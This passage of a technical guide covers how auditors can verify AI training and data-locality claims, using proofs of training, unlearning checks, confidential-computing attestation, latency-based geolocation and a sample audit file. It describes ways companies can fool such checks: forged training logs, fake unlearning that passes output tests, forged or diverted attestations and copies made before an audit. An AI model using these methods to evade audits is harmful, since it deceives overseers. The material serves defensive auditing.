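| Checking the proof | 1.9 seconds | 3.7 seconds |

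If the payments company trained B's model as an adapter on the 3-billion-weight Llama, with one pass through 4,000,000 records, proving the training at these rates would take about 35 years on one GPU. A thousand GPUs could finish in about 13 days. Proving larger batches might reduce the time per record, but Liao and colleagues measured only batches of one.

The proof would cover only the adapter, so it wouldn't reveal whether the base model's developer had already trained on text containing A's restricted data.

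Methods that need less computation prove less. In Liang and colleagues' own system, the company commits to a finished model's weights, the auditor then picks some text, and the company proves the model's loss on it. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove. An auditor in Country A could use this to check that the model being exported is the one that passed the leakage tests, without holding its weights. But a high loss on A's records can't show that the company never trained on them, because it only measures the model's outputs. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model's answers to a dataset signed by an authority without proving every training step, so it is less able to rule out the use of undeclared data.

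Even a complete proof depends on how people labeled the records. If B's dataset includes answers from A's assistant, or synthetic customers based on real ones in A, the proof will show that the company trained on exactly the data it declared. The auditor would still have to check where that data came from.

### Showing that the company removed it

An auditor can't prove that a model has unlearned data by showing that its weights match those of a model retrained without the data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) explains that training averages the gradients of the records in a batch, and different records can have the same average. In a toy model with one weight, a record from A with gradient 3 and a record from B with gradient 5 average 4. Two other records from B, with gradients 2 and 6, also average 4, so they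 produce the same update.

A dishonest company could edit its training log, replacing every batch that used the withdrawn records with other records that would have produced nearly the same update. The log would then describe a way to reach the existing weights without the withdrawn records. Thudi and colleagues did this for standard models and datasets, within a small error. They conclude that weights alone can't show whether a company has unlearned anything. The company can only offer evidence that it ran a particular procedure, and that the procedure removes data.

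Tests of a model's answers are also easy to fool when the company being audited controls those answers. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) describes fake unlearning methods that change a model's answers but not its internal representation of the data. On image and face classifiers, these fooled output-based checks about 97 per cent of the time. The paper's own check compares the internal calculations of the old and new models on the withdrawn data and on similar data that the company kept. It was right 98.9 per cent of the time for requests concerning a whole class of images and 94.9 per cent for those concerning individual images, and it rejected more than 99 per cent of the fakes.

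This would be a useful way to catch a company that did nothing. The auditor needs both models, the withdrawn records and software that reports the internal calculations accurately. Zhou and colleagues didn't test language models. A change inside the model also doesn't show that all of the data's influence has gone, and the relearning attacks described earlier are a good reason to check further. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, finds weaknesses both in methods that test a model's behaviour and in those that inspect its parameters.

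A process log is stronger evidence if the company fixed its contents before anyone asked for a deletion. With a signed hash tree and a seed calculated from the records, the company can't choose convenient replacements afterwards, because the seed determines which records go into which batch. Choi and colleagues say this rules out the known ways of forging a transcript. An auditor could then use a log like the one Abdullah X built to replay the training without the withdrawn records. The auditor would compare the result with the company's new model, allowing for small differences if the hardware or software doesn't match.

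When a small group of customers withdraws its data, retraining is probably the easiest remedy to audit. If 300 customers in Country A withdraw, the company can discard the country's adapter, commit to the other 999,700 records and train a new adapter from the same base. The auditor then repeats the training in Country A. This proves only that the new adapter was trained without the withdrawn data, and the old one may still exist in a backup.

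### Checking which software is running

Keeping data in a country is partly a question about machines: which ones process the data, what software they run and where they are. Confidential computing helps with the software. The processor encrypts a program's memory so that the owner of the server can't read or alter it, and it can produce an attestation, a signed statement about which software it is running. A typical exchange works like this:

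1. When the program starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software.
2. It signs the hash with a key that the auditor can trace back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The auditor, or software acting for the auditor, compares the hash with that of an approved program.
4. If they match, a key server in Country A releases the key that decrypts the restricted data.

The last step would make an encrypted copy of the data useless on an unapproved machine. The approved program could also use labels like those for agents to block restricted data from being sent anywhere else.

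Confidential computing can slow a server only slightly. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same server with and without it. Generating answers was about 1 to 3 per cent slower with well-configured software, but 30 to 40 per cent slower with some standard configurations. Training on eight GPUs was usually 10 to 13 per cent slower, because the GPUs have to encrypt the data they exchange. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

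Older hardware often protects only the main processor, so training a large model entirely inside the protected area is impractical. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) instead uses an ordinary GPU for the heavy calculations, while protected software keeps the model and checks random samples of the GPU's work by recalculating them. An auditor who relies on this method has to accept a small chance of missing an error.

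Researchers have also found ways to forge attestations. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (*DDRop*, 2026) forged them on machines with Intel's technology by attaching a small, cheap device to the server's memory. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's technology. Some security designs, such as *PAL*M* (2026), which uses attestation to certify properties of generative models, treat physical attacks as out of scope. That may be reasonable for a customer renting a server from a large cloud provider, but it is a poor assumption when the company under audit owns the server, since its staff can open the case.

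Even a genuine attestation may come from a different machine than the one receiving the data. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The researchers found that an attacker can divert a connection so that a customer checks a legitimate server but encrypts data for a compromised one. They tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The protocol confirms that software is unmodified, but not where the server is.

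### Checking where a machine is

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure customers that a protected machine is running in a data centre. A border rule also requires the right country, and an auditor can get some evidence of that from the speed of light. The auditor puts a reference server at a known place in Country A, sends an unpredictable number to the company's machine, and measures how long the machine takes to return it with a signature. The distance between them can't exceed

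d = v · t / 2

where t is the round-trip time and v is the speed of the signal. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a 10-millisecond round trip means that the machine is within about 1,000 km. Radio links and some newer kinds of fibre carry signals almost as fast as light in a vacuum, so a cautious auditor would use 1,500 km.

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance through ordinary fibre |
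|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km |
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km |

A fast reply shows that a machine is close to the reference server, because a machine can delay its reply but can't make the signal travel faster. A slow reply doesn't show that the machine is far away. Cables rarely run in a straight line and network equipment adds delay, so a machine may look much more distant than it is even if it doesn't deliberately delay its reply.

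The result is most useful in the middle of a large country. If the reference server is 150 km from the border, the round trip must take less than 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a machine on the other side. Several reference servers give overlapping circles, and the machine must be somewhere in the overlap. Near a border, the overlap may include part of Country B even when the measurements are very good.

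The signature's reliability also depends on its key staying secret. If someone has extracted the key from the chip, a small computer in A could sign the replies while another machine does the work in B. The auditor might also want to visit the data centre and check the machine's serial number.

### Copies made before the check

Suppose the company copies all 1,000,000 of Country A's records to a server in Country B on Monday. On Tuesday it moves its operations to an attested machine in A and asks for an audit. The attestation is genuine, the round trip takes half a millisecond, and every result is correct. But the copy in B still exists, and the original records don't show that anyone copied them. The auditor can't ask the company to delete the copy without knowing that it exists.

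Neither method can prove that data never left a country, because each describes only one machine at the time of the check. Repeating the checks every hour adds evidence only from that point on. To cover the past, the company needs records that begin when it collected the data, including who had access, which machines held the keys and what traffic crossed the border. The strongest arrangement is to encrypt each record as it arrives and release the keys only to attested machines in A. A copy made later would be unreadable without a key, but an employee who is allowed to see a customer's record could still photograph the screen.

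### The company's audit file

Suppose the payments company has chosen the shared-base design, with its base model in Country B and its adapter in Country A. Three hundred customers in A have since withdrawn their data, and the company still suspects the fraud firm in B. Its audit file might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Whom the auditor has to trust | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
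| The fraud firm trained a model on notes about A's customers | Five invented customers with random numbers, sealed before training; the rank of each number in the firm's model | The notary who kept the draws, and whoever ran the scoring | Which real customers' notes the firm used, and how it got them |
| B's base model learned nothing from A's records | A signed hash tree of the training data; a seed calculated from it; checkpoints; four retrained segments | The staff who labelled the records, and the suppliers of the public text | That the data contained no edited or mislabelled copies, and that the company added nothing in the other 36 segments |
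| A's adapter no longer reflects the 300 customers | A commitment to the other 999,700 records; a new adapter; the auditor's repeat of the training | Staff with access to backups, and whoever searched the remaining records for mentions of the 300 | That nobody kept the old adapter or anything made from it |
| A's records and adapter never left A | Encryption from the day of collection; attestations; delay measurements; access, key and network logs | The chip makers, the data-centre operator and the company's own administrators | That nobody made a copy before the logs began or by a route they don't cover |

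The rows differ in how much the auditor can check independently. The fraud firm can't easily explain away five well-ranked canaries, and the auditor can repeat the ranking. The last row depends heavily on the honesty of administrators who could have altered the logs. The company can make alteration harder by sending the auditor a hash of each day's logs, but this doesn't reveal events that the software never recorded.

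A company has to prepare much of the audit file before it collects data or trains a model. If it waits until after training, it can't go back and plant canaries, calculate the seed from the data or encrypt records at collection. It can still retrain a small adapter under supervision, but for a large model it may have little to offer beyond documents and sworn statements.

The file also contains restricted data, because its logs name customers and it includes A's records so that the auditor can repeat the adapter's training. The company should keep the full file in Country A and have the auditor work there. An auditor in Country B could receive the signed roots, the hashes of the approved software and the Country A auditor's conclusions, once someone has checked that they don't identify any of A's customers.
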